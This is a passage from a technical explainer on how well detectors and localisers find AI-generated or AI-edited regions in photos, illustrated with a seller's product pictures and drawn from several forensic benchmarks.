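The difference between x and D(E(x)) comes largely from sensor noise, the random grain that a camera adds to every pixel. The photo is x = s + n, where s is the scene and n is the noise. If training minimises the average squared difference between input and output, the best output for a given code is the mean of all the photos that produce that code. The code is much smaller than the picture, and the noise in one pixel doesn't help predict the noise in the next, so the code can't hold much of the noise. Photos of the same scene with different noise therefore produce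 nearly the same code. Averaging them cancels out the noise and leaves mostly s.

The loss appears in the power spectrum, which shows how much of a picture's variation is coarse (low frequency, such as a slow change of brightness across a wall) and how much is fine (high frequency, such as grain). If the decoder outputs the mean, its error is uncorrelated with its output, so at every frequency

power of the output = power of the photo − power of the error.

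The code loses mainly grain and fine texture, so most of the missing power is at high frequencies. That power is missing across the whole picture, including the parts nobody edited.

Nebioglu and colleagues also derive a limit on how much detail survives encoding and decoding. Each finer level requires four times as many values to describe the picture, but the capacity of the code stays the same, so the largest share of power that can be preserved falls by a factor of four with each step. This result assumes a decoder that minimises squared error, a code of limited capacity and Gaussian statistics at each level. Real autoencoders only partly fit these assumptions. Engineers usually also train them to produce sharp-looking texture, so the decoder invents some fine detail.

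That may be why Chen and colleagues observed the opposite effect. Their photos had more high-frequency power after a round trip, possibly because JPEG compression had already removed fine detail from the originals and the decoder put some back. The direction of the change seems to depend on the photo and the decoder, but both teams found that detectors respond to the change. In Chen and colleagues' test, a frequency-based detector called SAFE flagged 93% of photos after a round trip, although they looked identical to the originals.

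Nebioglu and colleagues measured where the change outside the mask comes from. Standard inpainting moved the spectrum of the unedited area by 18.4 units. Encoding and decoding the image without adding new content moved it by 17.9 units, or 97.3% of that total. Also running the denoiser, with the code held fixed, moved it by 18.2. Even a simple linear classifier, given only the power spectrum of the unedited area, distinguished inpainted pictures from real ones with an AUC of 0.941.

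### Restoring the original background

To test detectors, the researchers assembled 30,000 sets of three pictures. Each set contains a real photo, the same photo after standard inpainting, and the inpainted photo with its original background restored. The photos show faces, streets, rooms and everyday scenes. The researchers used three fairly old models for the inpainting, Stable Diffusion 1.4, OpenJourney and Kandinsky 2.2, and about half of the masks cover less than 5% of the picture. They saved every picture through the same JPEG process so that detectors couldn't rely on differences in file format.

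Both edited versions contain the same generated content inside the mask. A detector that responded to this content should do about equally well on both.

| Detector | Accuracy, standard inpainting | Accuracy, background restored | Share of restored edits caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corvi2023 | 94.2% | 55.4% | 11.4% |
| Hive | 91.4% | 54.8% | 10.2% |
| Sightengine | 92.6% | 55.5% | 12.0% |
| DDA | 97.6% | 58.4% | 19.5% |
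| B-Free | 97.4% | 81.1% | 64.9% |

Corvi2023, an academic detector, caught 89.0% of the edits made with standard inpainting but only 11.4% after the researchers restored the background. Hive and Sightengine, which they tested on 1,000 images each, fell almost as far. Some older academic detectors were close to guessing even on standard inpainting. CNNDetection, for example, had an accuracy of 50.3%, and guessing would give 50% because the test used equal numbers of real photos and edits.

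The seam created by restoring the background doesn't explain the drop in accuracy. The researchers tried seven ways of joining the two parts, and accuracy stayed between 53% and 62% with all of them. General loss of quality doesn't explain the drop either. After blurring, an added spot of light, or moderate JPEG compression, Hive's accuracy on standard inpainting was still at least 88% and Sightengine's was about 70% or more.

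Not all detectors cope with compression as well as Hive. Cui, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *GlobalForge* that detectors generally lose accuracy on shared images because training fits them to patterns among neighbouring pixels, which blur and JPEG compression easily destroy. One detector in Duan's study caught 99.3% of AI images before JPEG compression but only 3.2% after. Guillaro and colleagues collected 1,400 versions of real and fake images that had gone viral. Within a day of the first post, most of the detectors they compared were below 70% accuracy, while their own, B-Free, averaged around 92% even many days later. A picture from a marketplace may therefore score low only because of how the website processed the file.

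B-Free also held up best against restored backgrounds, probably because it was trained on them. For its training set, Guillaro and colleagues made six altered versions of each of 51,517 photos and restored the original background in some of them. B-Free still missed many small edits. When the background was restored, it detected 99% of edits covering more than 40% of the picture, 90% of those between 20% and 40%, 65% of those between 10% and 20%, and 51% of those below 5%. After standard inpainting, it detected at least 95% in each of these size groups.

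B-Free misses about half of the smallest edits, which would usually include a repaired scratch or an altered label on a product photo. Nebioglu and colleagues describe the 51% as chance level, but that seems too harsh because B-Free wrongly flags only about 2% of real photos, whereas a coin toss would flag half.

### Real content flagged, generated content missed

Standard inpainting both adds generated content and alters the background. To find out which change Corvi2023 responds to, the researchers made versions with only one of the changes and ran the detector on them.

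| Picture | Generated content? | Background after a round trip? | Flagged as AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real photo | No | No | 1% |
| Real photo after a round trip | No | Yes | 91% |
| Real object on a processed background | No | Yes | 88% |
| Standard inpainting | Yes | Yes | 89% |
| Inpainting with the original background restored | Yes | No | 11% |

Replacing the generated object with the real one barely changed the detection rate (89% against 88%), while replacing the background lowered it by 78 percentage points. The study labels every row "real" and so treats a low rate as correct, but the last two rows contain generated content. The 89% are therefore correct detections, and the 11% means that Corvi2023 missed nearly nine in ten edits.

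Corvi2023 therefore flags photos in which a model invented nothing and passes photos with an object that never existed. Other detectors also wrongly flag real photos. After a round trip, DDA flagged 94% of them, as its training would suggest, and two other academic detectors, C2P-CLIP and SPAI, flagged 68% and 61%. Tests of several detectors on masked inputs led to similar conclusions.

The seller's repaired scratch covers 1% of the frame. A detector like Corvi2023 will probably flag the picture if her software saves the full regeneration, but will probably pass it if the software splices the repair into the original photo. The bottle and the repair look the same to a buyer in both files. Version E is likely to trigger a false alarm, at least if "AI" means that the scene is invented, because the enhancer leaves traces in a photo of a real bottle and counter.

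The same doubt applies to the T1 phone pictures. If AI or Not's detector behaves like the ones Nebioglu and colleagues tested, it could give the same verdict on a conventional 3D render sharpened with an AI enhancer as on a phone image generated from text. They didn't test AI or Not, so this is only a possibility, but nothing in the company's blog post rules it out.

Pictures with restored backgrounds are common. Photoshop's Generative Fill keeps the original pixels outside the edited region, and Automatic1111, a popular interface for Stable Diffusion, and the programming library diffusers can do the same. On pictures the researchers edited with these tools alone, Corvi2023's accuracy was 56.7% to 58.1% and B-Free's was 81.8% to 82.9%, close to the figures for pictures whose backgrounds the researchers had restored themselves.

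Users have good reason to want this, because the decoder can blur lettering or distort faces that they didn't mean to change. A low score on an edited photo is therefore not evidence that anyone tried to hide the edit, and it is only weak evidence that nobody used AI.

### How people and retrained detectors did

People respond to the background too, though less than the detectors do. The study's 153 participants, from ten countries, each judged 20 pictures without a time limit. They correctly classified 71.6% of the real photos, 63.8% of the standard inpaintings and 56.2% of the edits with a restored background. The difference between the two kinds of edit is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.002).

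Restoring the background lowered accuracy most for portraits, from 70.6% to 55.1% when the mask lay away from the face. In street scenes, where signs and lettering stood outside the mask, accuracy fell from 61.7% to 56.5%, and in pictures of rooms it hardly changed (57.9% to 57.3%). Participants had apparently noticed that the decoder had slightly distorted faces, and perhaps lettering, outside the edited region. This suggests that restoring the background makes little difference to human viewers of product photos without people or lettering. If the product has a label, though, distortion in it might give the edit away.

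In the study by Nebioglu and colleagues, participants could tell photos with restored backgrounds from real ones to some extent, calling 56.2% of the edits fake but only 28.4% of the real photos. Averaged over real photos and edits, their accuracy was 63.9%, compared with about 55% for Hive and Sightengine. These figures support a milder conclusion than the paper's, which is that people and machines both fail on restored backgrounds, with people close to guessing. The comparison with detectors is rough because participants saw far fewer pictures, but it gives no reason to drop human inspection when a detector has found nothing.

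The researchers also tried to fix the problem by training four standard networks on one kind of edit at a time. When trained on standard inpainting, a network based on CLIP, a widely used model of images and text, scored 98.4% on that kind of edit but only 59.8% on restored backgrounds. When trained on restored backgrounds, it scored 75.3% on those and 68.8% on standard inpainting.

Training on both kinds of edit was a reasonable compromise. An EfficientNet network trained on equal shares of each scored 88.8% on standard inpainting and 68.1% on restored backgrounds, but only 57.8% on restored backgrounds from FLUX.1, a model absent from its training data. The researchers estimate a gain of only about 7.5 percentage points for each tenfold increase in data.

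Further training can make a good detector worse. When the researchers continued training B-Free with standard inpainting, its accuracy on restored backgrounds fell from 81.1% to 62.8%. This is some of the study's best evidence that the background trace is a shortcut. A network trained on pictures that contain the trace comes to depend on it, even if the network could previously detect the generated content itself.

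The experiment doesn't cover closed commercial editors that redraw the whole picture, because restoring the background exactly requires the mask, which these editors don't provide. This gap is important because the chat-based tools that a seller would probably use for version B are among them. Nebioglu and colleagues expect detectors to depend on the global trace at least as much with these editors, which is plausible but untested.

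Newer models may also leave weaker traces. In a smaller comparison, Corvi2023's accuracy on standard inpainting was 95.1% for Stable Diffusion 1.4, 91.7% for Stable Diffusion XL and 88.2% for FLUX.1 Fill, whose autoencoder keeps more information. It fell to 54.8% for RePaint, which works directly on pixels and has no autoencoder. Accuracy correlated almost perfectly with the amount of change in the background, but four models are a small sample. RePaint is also too slow for everyday use, taking about nine minutes for a small picture. If fast models without an autoencoder become common, detectors that depend on decoder traces will need to use other signals. *Aligned Datasets Improve Detection of Latent Diffusion-Generated Images* leaves training detectors for such models to future work.

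### How much of the picture a model has to change

In December 2025, Pandolfini and colleagues at the University of Bologna examined how the size of an edit affects whole-image scores. They trained three detectors to tell real photos from fully synthetic images, using no inpainted images. They then tested the detectors on 337,272 edited pictures and 30,620 real ones from three existing collections.

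All three detectors were close to guessing when the edit covered less than 5% of the picture. Their results improved substantially above 20% and were strong above 50%. The best detector, built on a vision model called DINOv3, did as well as it did on fully synthetic images once the edit covered about 65%. The detector built on the older DINOv2 needed more than 80%.

The researchers also compared image models and found that edits from Firefly and FLUX.1 were the hardest to detect. They attribute this to output quality, but the size of the edits is a simpler explanation.

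| Image model | Average edited area | AUC of the DINOv3 detector |
|---|---|---|
| LaMa, BrushNet, PowerPaint, MAT | 56.4% | 0.88 to 0.90 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 36.9% | 0.83 |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | 9.8% | 0.67 |
| Firefly and three FLUX.1 models | 5.5% | 0.41 to 0.45 |

The ranking by AUC matches the ranking by edited area. An AUC below 0.5 means that the detector tended to score real photos slightly higher than the edits, so its scores didn't help identify the edits. Quality may also affect the AUC, but this comparison can't show by how much. Other detectors can detect FLUX.1 when it regenerates the whole picture. In Nebioglu and colleagues' tests, B-Free reached 95.9% on standard inpainting with FLUX.1.

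The Bologna study's conclusion lists fully regenerated pictures among the cases where detection is particularly strong, but then reports that performance drops for them. The data give both statements some support. The DINOv3 detector had AUCs of 0.96 and 0.92 on fully regenerated pictures from Stable Diffusion 2 and Stable Diffusion XL. Across everything the researchers classed as full regeneration, its AUC was only 0.60, lower than the 0.71 for masked inpainting. But the full-regeneration class includes Firefly, from which Mareen and colleagues obtained only spliced edits, so the 0.60 probably reflects a mix of pictures with decoder traces everywhere and pictures with traces in one small region.

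Resizing may also have made the small edits harder to detect. Pandolfini and colleagues resized every picture to the dimensions the detector expects. Guillaro and colleagues avoid resizing because it can weaken fine traces. Their detector, B-Free, analyses large crops at full resolution and averages their scores, but one crop with a generated label may have little effect on the average when several others show only untouched counter.

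Together, the two studies suggest that the size of the edited area matters mainly when the rest of the picture is original. B-Free detected 95% of even the smallest edits when the decoder had also redrawn everything around them. Version C of the seller's picture, with 80% of its pixels from a model, is therefore a fairly promising case for a whole-image detector, although neither study tested photographed products on generated counters. If she photographs both the bottle and the counter and has a model add a small sprig of lavender beside the cap, the score will probably be low, just as low as it would be without the lavender. Pandolfini and colleagues recommend combining whole-image scores with localisers, which map the pixels they classify as altered or generated.

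## Methods that map the altered region

A localiser scores every pixel or small patch and draws the scores as a map. If the seller has edited out a scratch on the bottle's cap, a good map is dark except for a spot on the cap. Older localisers look for a break in the traces that cameras and file formats leave across a photo. Newer ones check each patch for traces of an image generator. A break shows only that two parts of a picture have different origins or were processed differently, whereas a reliable generator trace would show which part came from a model.

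### A camera's noise pattern

The pixels on a camera sensor are not all equally sensitive to light. One may record 0.5% too much and its neighbour 0.3% too little, and they do this in every photo. In 2006 Lukáš, Fridrich and Goljan used this pattern to identify individual cameras. A common model of it is

I = I₀ + I₀·K + n

where I is the recorded picture, I₀ is what a perfect sensor would have recorded, K is the camera's fixed pattern and n is all the noise that changes from shot to shot.

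To estimate K, an investigator needs a few dozen photos from the camera. She runs a denoising filter F over each photo and keeps what the filter removes, W = I − F(I). Most of the scene drops out of W, and combining many photos largely cancels n:

K̂ = Σ WᵢIᵢ / Σ Iᵢ²

She then computes W for the suspect picture and checks, block by block, how well it correlates with the pattern that the camera should have left there:

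ρ = corr(W, I·K̂)

ρ is usually small even in an untouched photo, because the other noise is much stronger than the pattern. She therefore sets a threshold using photos from other cameras and works with large blocks, typically about 128 by 128 pixels. The repaired scratch covers 1% of a 1,000 by 1,000 pixel picture, so it would fit inside a single block.

If ρ is close to zero in an area, the camera's pattern is missing there. A model may have generated the area, or the seller may have pasted it from another camera's photo. Overexposure also removes the pattern, because pixels that all record the maximum value carry no trace of it. This is a serious problem for product photos, which often have a pure white background.

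A match is more informative, because if the bottle carries the pattern of the seller's camera, its pixels almost certainly came from that camera, although the seller could have photographed a print or a screen. Enlarging or moving a cut-out also enlarges or moves its pattern, so the investigator has to search for the right scale and position. The investigator also needs the camera or a set of its photos, which a buyer or a marketplace rarely has.

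### What repeated JPEG saving leaves behind

Methods that use traces of JPEG compression need no reference camera. A JPEG encoder divides a picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and converts each block into 64 coefficients, which describe its coarse and fine variation. It then divides each coefficient by a step size and rounds the result.

The rounding leaves faint edges along the block borders, every eight pixels. If the seller pastes in a bottle from another JPEG file, the cut-out keeps its old block borders. These line up with the borders in the new picture only if she moved the cut-out by a multiple of eight pixels both horizontally and vertically, which has a 1 in 64 chance if the placement is random.

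Saving a file twice leaves another trace. If the step size for one coefficient is 5 in the first save and 3 in the second, the first save rounds the coefficient to a multiple of 5. The second save divides by 3 and rounds, so 0, 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30 become 0, 2, 3, 5, 7, 8 and 10. A count over many blocks therefore has gaps at 1, 4, 6 and 9.

Suppose the seller opens a JPEG photo, has a model repair the scratch, splices the repair into the original and saves the file. The pixels around the repair have gone through both saves, so they show the gaps. The repaired pixels have gone through only the second save, so they include the missing values.

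The test can fail if the original was never a JPEG file, if a coarse second save hides the gaps, or if resizing between the saves breaks up the old blocks. Most marketplaces resize and recompress uploads, so the file on the seller's computer is much better evidence than the copy on the website.

### How CAT-Net and TruFor combine such traces

CAT-Net, a neural network that Kwon, Yu and colleagues introduced in 2021, automates the JPEG test. One branch of the network analyses the picture's colours. The other analyses the JPEG coefficients and the table of step sizes, and the developers first trained this branch to tell blocks saved once from blocks saved twice. The network combines both branches into a map, so it can pick up a visible seam as well as a difference in compression.

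TruFor, by Guillaro and colleagues, extends the noise-pattern idea to cameras that the investigator has never seen. One network turns the picture into a noise-like fingerprint. It was trained on patches of real photos to produce similar fingerprints for patches that share both a camera model and an editing history, and different fingerprints otherwise. A second network compares the fingerprint with the colour picture and maps the areas that don't fit the rest. TruFor also outputs a second map that shows how far to trust the first.

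MMFusion, the third localiser that performs well in the tests below, combines several such forensic signals. All three can find an AI edit because it interrupts the traces in the photo around it, without relying on features specific to image models' output.

### Searching for the generator patch by patch

AEROBLADE, a 2024 method by Ricker, Lukovnikov and Fischer, was an early attempt to find the generated pixels themselves. It sends a picture x through the autoencoders of several image models and measures how much each one changes it:

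error(x) = min d(x, D(E(x)))

E and D are the encoder and decoder, d measures visible difference, and the minimum is over the available autoencoders. Encoding and decoding an image tends to change it less if it came from a decoder than if it is a photo, so a small error suggests that the image was generated. The method needs no training. Its developers used it mainly to score whole images, but a map of the error can also reveal an inpainted area.

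Such a map has two weaknesses for product pictures. The autoencoder reproduces a plain white background well even if the background was photographed, because there is little detail to lose. The method also needs an autoencoder close to the one that made the picture, which is rarely available for commercial tools.

DinoLizer (2025) learns the trace from examples. Its developers started with a version of the vision model DINOv2 already trained on B-Free's training pictures to detect synthetic images. They added a simple classifier that scores each patch of 14 by 14 pixels. For larger pictures, the software moves a window across the image and combines the results. In training, the developers labeled an area as altered only if its content had changed, so areas that were merely regenerated counted as original.

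If a model repairs a scratch but regenerates the whole picture in the process, a map of generated pixels should cover the whole frame, while a map of changed content should cover only the scratch. Both maps are reasonable, but they show different things. Benchmarks differ in which map counts as correct, so their scores aren't directly comparable.

### The TGIF2 benchmark

TGIF2, which Mareen and colleagues released in March 2026, is the most useful test of localisers for this purpose because it contains both spliced and fully regenerated versions of the same edits. It has 271,788 edited pictures made from 3,124 photos of everyday scenes, in 19 groups that differ by image model, type of mask and type of edit.

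For most of the edits, the mask followed an object's outline or the rectangle around it, and the model had to generate an object of the same kind. For the others, the software placed a rectangle at random, up to 60% of the picture's width and height, and gave the model no text prompt. A localiser that has learned to pick out prominent objects, instead of the traces that editing leaves, should do worse on the random rectangles.

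The researchers score each map with F1:

F1 = 2·TP / (2·TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of altered pixels that the map marks, FP the number of unaltered pixels it marks, and FN the number of altered pixels it misses. Suppose a seller's edit covers 200,000 pixels, and a map marks 150,000 of them plus 50,000 unaltered ones. The map's F1 is 300,000 / 400,000, or 0.75. An investigator could easily locate the edit from such a map.

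Mareen and colleagues tested eight localisers as their developers had published them. CAT-Net's average score across all image models and masks was 0.89 on spliced edits and 0.02 on fully regenerated ones. TruFor's average fell from 0.75 to 0.14, and MMFusion's from 0.64 to 0.13.

| Localiser | Spliced, object masks | Spliced, random masks | Fully regenerated, object masks | Fully regenerated, random masks |
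|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAT-Net | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| TruFor | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.22 | 0.08 |
| MMFusion | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.20 | 0.06 |

The other five localisers averaged between 0.00 and 0.18 even on spliced edits, so the reliability of a map depends on which program made it. A few did better on Adobe Firefly's edits. ManTraNet, for example, scored 0.56 on those and at most 0.15 on spliced edits from any other model.

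CAT-Net scored between 0.86 and 0.93 on spliced edits in every group. This consistency fits its design, since it can rely on the history of the surrounding photo and doesn't need to recognise the image model. TruFor scored 0.87 on random rectangles from Stable Diffusion 2 but 0.58 on those from FLUX.1 dev, and MMFusion's score fell from 0.74 to 0.45.

The researchers averaged F1 over edited pictures only, so these figures don't measure false alarms on real photos. CAT-Net's 0.89 means its map is usually accurate when a picture contains a splice. An investigator who doesn't yet know whether a picture has been edited also needs the false-positive rate, ideally measured on retouched catalogue photos like the one she is examining.

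### Why the boundary vanishes

In a spliced edit, only the pixels outside the mask still carry the camera's noise and the traces of earlier JPEG saves. In a full regeneration, the decoder computes the pixels on both sides of the mask. Passing the image through the encoder and decoder removes most of the sensor noise everywhere, and the output's DCT coefficients no longer keep to the multiples that the first JPEG save produced. If the seller then saves the file as a JPEG, both sides also go through the same compression, so CAT-Net has almost no difference to detect.

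TruFor's 0.14 looks a little better, but part of that score probably comes from marking prominent objects whether or not they were edited, which will sometimes be correct when the edits replace objects. On fully regenerated edits from FLUX.1 schnell, TruFor scored 0.33 with object masks and 0.09 with random rectangles.

For the same picture, a whole-image detector may give a clear result. In TGIF2, B-Free separated fully regenerated edits by the two Stable Diffusion models from real photos almost perfectly, and reached an AUC of 0.85 to 0.88 on FLUX.1 edits with object masks. A fully regenerated edit should therefore produce an empty map and a high whole-image score, but so should version A, which was generated from text, and version B, which was re-rendered from a photo.

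### Training on regenerated pictures

An edit that regenerates the whole image may still leave some evidence of where the change was made. The latent code roughly matches the original photo outside the mask, but the denoiser generated it from noise inside the mask, so the two areas may differ in texture even though the same decoder processed both.

To see whether localisers can learn this difference, Mareen and colleagues continued training TruFor and MMFusion on fully regenerated edits, drawn equally from Stable Diffusion 2, Stable Diffusion XL and the FLUX.1 family. TruFor's average F1 rose from 0.14 to 0.75, and MMFusion's from 0.13 to 0.74. The test pictures contained object categories that were absent from the training pictures, so the localisers hadn't just memorised those objects.

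The improvement depends heavily on having trained with the right image model, as TruFor's scores on fully regenerated edits with object masks show.

| Further training on edits from | Stable Diffusion 2 | Stable Diffusion XL | FLUX.1 dev |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2 | 0.49 | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 0.09 | 0.66 | 0.08 |
| Three FLUX.1 models | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.86 |
| All of these, plus random masks | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.82 |

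A localiser trained on FLUX.1 output worked extremely well on FLUX.1 but was nearly useless on Stable Diffusion 2. An investigator with a product picture from an unknown commercial editor can't tell whether the localiser works on that editor's output. An empty map may mean that the picture is unedited, or that the localiser wasn't trained on output from that editor.

The researchers couldn't explain why the FLUX.1 edits were so much easier to localise after training. They checked whether picture quality was responsible but found no such pattern across the models. Among individual edits, the more attractive ones were slightly easier to localise (correlations of about 0.3 to 0.4), so a convincing edit isn't necessarily hard for software to find.

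Training on object masks alone also made the bias towards objects worse. After this training, TruFor scored 0.69 on objects from FLUX.1 dev but 0.46 on random rectangles. In one picture of a tennis racket, the image generator had redrawn a rectangle in the background and visibly changed a sign. A version of TruFor trained on objects from Stable Diffusion 2 missed the sign and marked the unedited racket.

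When the researchers added random rectangles to the training set, TruFor's score on rectangles generated by FLUX.1 dev rose from 0.46 to 0.88, and its score on objects rose from 0.69 to 0.82. This remedy is simple, but many datasets contain only edited objects. The bias towards objects is a particular problem for product photos, where the product is nearly always the most prominent object. If a map highlights a bottle, for example, the investigator can run the same localiser on an unedited photo of a bottle. If it highlights that bottle too, the first map is weak evidence of editing.

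### What an AI enhancer does to the map

Even a spliced edit can lose its boundary later. Mareen and colleagues enlarged spliced edits by a factor of two or four with Real-ESRGAN, a popular AI enhancer, then shrank them back to their original size. For comparison, they did the same with bicubic interpolation, a conventional, non-AI resizing formula.

| Localiser | Spliced edit as saved | After conventional resizing (2×) | After the AI enhancer (2×) |
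|---|---|---|---|
| CAT-Net | 0.87 | 0.76 | 0.06 |
| TruFor | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.21 |
| MMFusion | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.18 |

Conventional resizing changed the scores only a little, so resizing isn't the main problem. The enhancer's network redraws fine detail across the whole picture, replacing the old noise and compression traces both inside and outside the altered region. Full regeneration has the same effect, but during the edit rather than afterward. Mareen and colleagues point to similar results for JPEG AI, a compression format that uses neural networks.

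Enhanced pictures are probably common on marketplaces, and sellers have ordinary reasons to sharpen or enlarge a product photo, so enhancement isn't evidence that somebody wanted to hide an edit. An empty map of an enhanced picture also isn't evidence that nobody edited it. CAT-Net would probably have found the pasted bottle in the manual composite before enhancement, but would probably miss it in Version E, the enhanced copy. Investigators should test the file from before the enhancement if they can obtain it.

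Running fully regenerated edits through the enhancer at 2× affected whole-image detectors less uniformly. B-Free's AUC fell only from 0.92 to 0.86, while PatchCraft's fell from 0.95 to 0.53, close to guessing.

### Unfamiliar tools and edits without a mask

TGIF2 covers only edits that start with a mask. Instruction-based editors need only a typed request and don't provide a mask, so researchers have to decide afterwards what the correct map of the altered region should be.

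In *UniAIDet*, Zhang and Wan (2025) use a test set of about 80,000 real and generated pictures, with output from 20 models, including the instruction-based editors Qwen-Image-Edit, OmniGen-2 and SeedDream-Edit. They compared each edited picture with its original, kept the areas where the colour values differed clearly, and pasted those areas back into the original. This gives an exact map of the altered region, but it also turns every instruction-based edit into a spliced one. The test therefore leaves out the files these editors output, which have small changes everywhere.

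The localisers still did badly. Zhang and Wan scored them by intersection over union (IoU), the overlap between the predicted and true regions divided by their combined area. The map with an F1 of 0.75 in the earlier example would have an IoU of 0.60. On photos, HiFi-Net averaged 0.04, SIDA 0.10 and FakeShield 0.18. FakeShield also wrongly flagged 45% of the real photos. Zhang and Wan conclude that methods for detecting and localising generated content are far from mature. That may be too broad for localisation, because they didn't test CAT-Net or TruFor, which do best on spliced edits.

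For *ManipShield*, trained annotators compared 100,000 edited pictures with the originals and drew boxes around every change they could see. The pictures came from a set of 455,000 produced with 25 editors. *ManipShield* uses boxes because editing often changes pixels far outside the intended area, and the boxes are meant to mark only changes that alter what a viewer perceives.

Their own localiser, a language model that also processes images, was tested on four editors absent from its training. It reached a box IoU of 0.70 to 0.71 on FLUX Kontext, Nano Banana and GPT-Image, and 0.72 on Seedream 4, compared with 0.73 to 0.80 on familiar editors. Its accuracy in deciding whether a picture had been edited fell further, from about 97% on familiar editors to between 81% and 83% on unfamiliar ones.

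These are the best published figures here for tools like those behind version B, but they don't show that the localiser finds generator traces. Grounding DINO, an ordinary object-finding program, reached 0.66 to 0.69 on the same four editors after training on the same boxes. A program can apparently reach most of that score by learning which things people tend to edit. In a product picture, such a program would often mark the product, whether or not anyone had edited it. A box also can't show that the model altered a single digit on the label unless the annotators noticed the change.

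*NeXT-IMDL* (2025) is a broader test of how well localisers cope with the unfamiliar. It contains 558,269 edited pictures from 32 tools. The researchers trained six localisers on some of the data and tested them on pictures that differed in one respect, such as the tool, the kind of edit, the type of object or the size of the edited area. MaskCLIP, which combines two large pretrained vision models, was the best of the six but still had large gaps:

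- After training on added objects, it scored an F1 of 0.64 to 0.86 on other added objects but less than 0.08 on removed ones. A repaired scratch is a removal.
- After training on the last of three size classes, which seem to run from small to large, it scored 0.72 on that class and 0.11 on the first.
- After training on academic tools, it scored 0.57 at best on edits from the Chinese photo app Meitu and 0.24 on edits from Photoshop.

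Training on removals carried over better to other kinds of edit than training on other edits did to removals. The researchers suggest that a removal adds no new object to recognise, so the localiser has to learn what generated filling looks like. This is the same lesson as with the random rectangles in TGIF2.

TruFor scored 0.79 on Firefly edits made in Photoshop in *TGIF2*, but no more than 0.03 on Photoshop edits in *NeXT-IMDL*, probably because the two papers tested different versions of it. *TGIF2* used the published version, which was trained on conventional splices. *NeXT-IMDL* retrained it on AI edits, without separating those that keep the original pixels around the mask from those that don't. A network trained on a mixture of the two may stop relying on the boundary, which is the best clue in a Photoshop edit. Neither benchmark tests this explanation directly.

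NeXT-IMDL includes pictures from GPT-Image-1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, the editors closest to version B, but only for deciding whether a picture is edited, not for mapping the edit.

Many datasets also lack edited backgrounds. Most researchers have a model replace an object, whereas sellers often keep the object and replace everything else. According to Mareen and colleagues, BR-Gen, a collection of about 150,000 locally edited pictures, includes edits to backgrounds and secondary objects as well as to the main object. It is therefore a better match for pictures like version C, although all its edits are spliced.

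### Training without maps

If nobody knows the correct map for an instruction-based edit, one option is to train without maps. In *Less Supervision, Better Generalization*, Lee, Jeon and colleagues (2026) proposed a localiser that learns only from pictures labelled real or fake. They argue that masks can mislead a localiser. The round trip leaves traces outside the mask too, but conventional training labels those pixels "real", so the network learns to ignore evidence that might also have helped with other generators.

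Their method takes up AEROBLADE's idea. The software sends the picture through the autoencoder of an early Stable Diffusion model and records the difference at each pixel, |I − D(E(I))|. A network combines these differences with other features of the picture and gives a score sᵢ to each cell of a 16 by 16 grid. It then computes one score for the whole picture as a weighted average,

S = Σ αᵢsᵢ

in which the most suspicious cells get the largest weights αᵢ. Training pushes S for every fake picture above S for every real one by a set margin. The network can achieve this only by finding cells that tend to look suspicious in fakes and not in real photos, and those cells become the map. Without the autoencoder differences, F1 fell from 0.49 to 0.38 in the researchers' tests.

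Lee and colleagues trained their localiser on Stable Diffusion 1.5 alone and tested it on pictures partly edited by other models. Its average F1 on four unseen models was 0.39, slightly below the 0.42 of MaskCLIP, which was trained on exact masks. On FLUX.1, the least similar model, the localiser scored 0.29 and MaskCLIP scored 0.18. On a separate collection of edits by GLIDE, an older model that works directly on pixels, the localiser scored 0.42 and TruFor scored 0.25.

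A map that marks the whole picture as altered gives a baseline for these scores. If the edit covers a share a of the picture, that map scores 2a/(1 + a), which is 0.33 for an edit covering 20%. One of the weaker methods in the comparison scored between 0.25 and 0.26 on every generator, which suggests that it marks nearly everything in every picture. A score of 0.29 on FLUX.1 is a small gain over that.

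When the researchers added fully synthetic pictures to training and testing, their localiser averaged 0.31 on unseen models and MaskCLIP averaged 0.29. The correct map of a synthetic picture covers the entire frame, so a score this low means that the localiser usually leaves much of the picture unmarked. This may be because the software adjusts each map to its own average before applying the threshold. The adjustment favours cells that stand out from their neighbours, and no cell should stand out in version B.

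The coarse grid is another limit. On a picture 1,000 pixels wide, each cell is about 63 pixels across, so the repaired scratch would cover only a few cells, and a changed digit on the label might cover only part of one.

The approach makes it easier to keep up with new editors because researchers need only the editors' output, not masks. When Lee and colleagues replaced part of the training set with pictures from one more model, without changing the set's size, F1 on FLUX.1 rose from 0.24 to between 0.29 and 0.31, depending on which model they added. For an investigator, the age and variety of a localiser's training data may therefore matter as much as its design.

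### Two histories, but which side is generated?

If a map shows a sharp outline around the bottle, the investigator can conclude with some confidence that the pixels of the bottle and the counter were produced or processed differently, but not that the bottle is fake or that anyone used AI.

Ideal versions of the two kinds of map should show the following for the seller's pictures. The entries follow from how the methods work, but none of the benchmarks tests this exact set.

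| Picture | Map of broken camera and JPEG traces | Map of generator traces |
|---|---|---|
| A: generated from text | Empty | Whole picture |
| B: re-rendered from a photo | Empty | Whole picture |
| C: photographed bottle, generated counter | Outline of the bottle | Counter |
| D: photographed bottle, photographed counter | Outline of the bottle | Empty |
| E: version D after a generative enhancer | Empty | Whole picture |
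| Scratch repaired with a spliced edit | Scratch | Scratch |
| Scratch repaired with full regeneration | Empty | Whole picture |

The first kind of map can't separate C from D, because a hand-pasted photograph breaks the noise and compression traces just as a generated region does. A price badge or shop logo placed over an untouched photo can break them too. D may show no outline if both photos came from the same camera with the same settings, especially if the seller exported them together at a new size.

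A localiser learns which side of an outline to mark as "altered" largely from its training examples, in which the altered part was often an object on an untouched background. In version C, it may well mark the photographed bottle and leave the generated counter unmarked. An investigator who takes the marked area to be the AI-generated part would then misidentify both.

The second kind of map could in principle separate C from D, but it fails to distinguish A, B, E and the regenerated repair. It can also mislead about a single part. If the seller enlarges only the cut-out bottle with an AI enhancer and pastes it onto a photographed counter, a correct map of generator traces will cover the bottle because a model produced its pixels, even though the bottle exists.

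Among these signals, only the camera's noise pattern can positively link one side of an outline to a camera, and the investigator needs that camera or photos taken with it. Without either, the investigator can use the outline as a guide to where the parts meet and then test the bottle and the counter separately.

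## Masking and cropping an image to find where the traces are

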